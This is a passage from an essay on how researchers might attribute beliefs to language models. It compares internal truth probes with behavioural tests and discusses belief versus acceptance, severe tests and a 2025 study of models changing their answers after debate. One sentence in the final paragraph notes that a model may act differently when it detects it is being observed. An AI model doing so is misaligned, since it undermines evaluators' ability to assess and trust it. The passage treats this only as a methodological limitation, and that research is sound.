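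Even a probe that tracks truth might not be detecting beliefs. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. During a trial, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions and has to be fairly consistent, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. The difference appears when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

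Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour and to vary the prompts, tools and conversation history. They ask for what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. A set containing only sentences that experts are wrong about would be a severe test of whether the probe tracks truth, but the 1,000 sentences are not. PCS could adopt this requirement, which makes the demand for testable explanations more exact.

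As an example of their approach, they describe a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. Models answered questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their answers and their choices shifted. The researchers established this without examining the models' internal activity.

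Friedman and Duede are right that a probe tested on one kind of sentence can't establish a belief. Such a probe wouldn't meet the PCS standard either, because an ordinary stability test would include rewording the sentences. Some early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not", but Friedman and Duede say later work overcame many of these problems. Researchers can also use probes in the varied settings that Friedman and Duede recommend. To separate belief from acceptance, they could change what is at stake in a prompt, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the probe's output changes.

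Behavioural tests also have weaknesses, several of which Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Models' reports about themselves are often misleading, a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Internal evidence could help with each of these problems. The two positions also overlap. Chalmers wants to interpret behaviour as well as mechanisms, and Friedman and Duede think internal methods are worth pursuing, though not as the largest part of the work.
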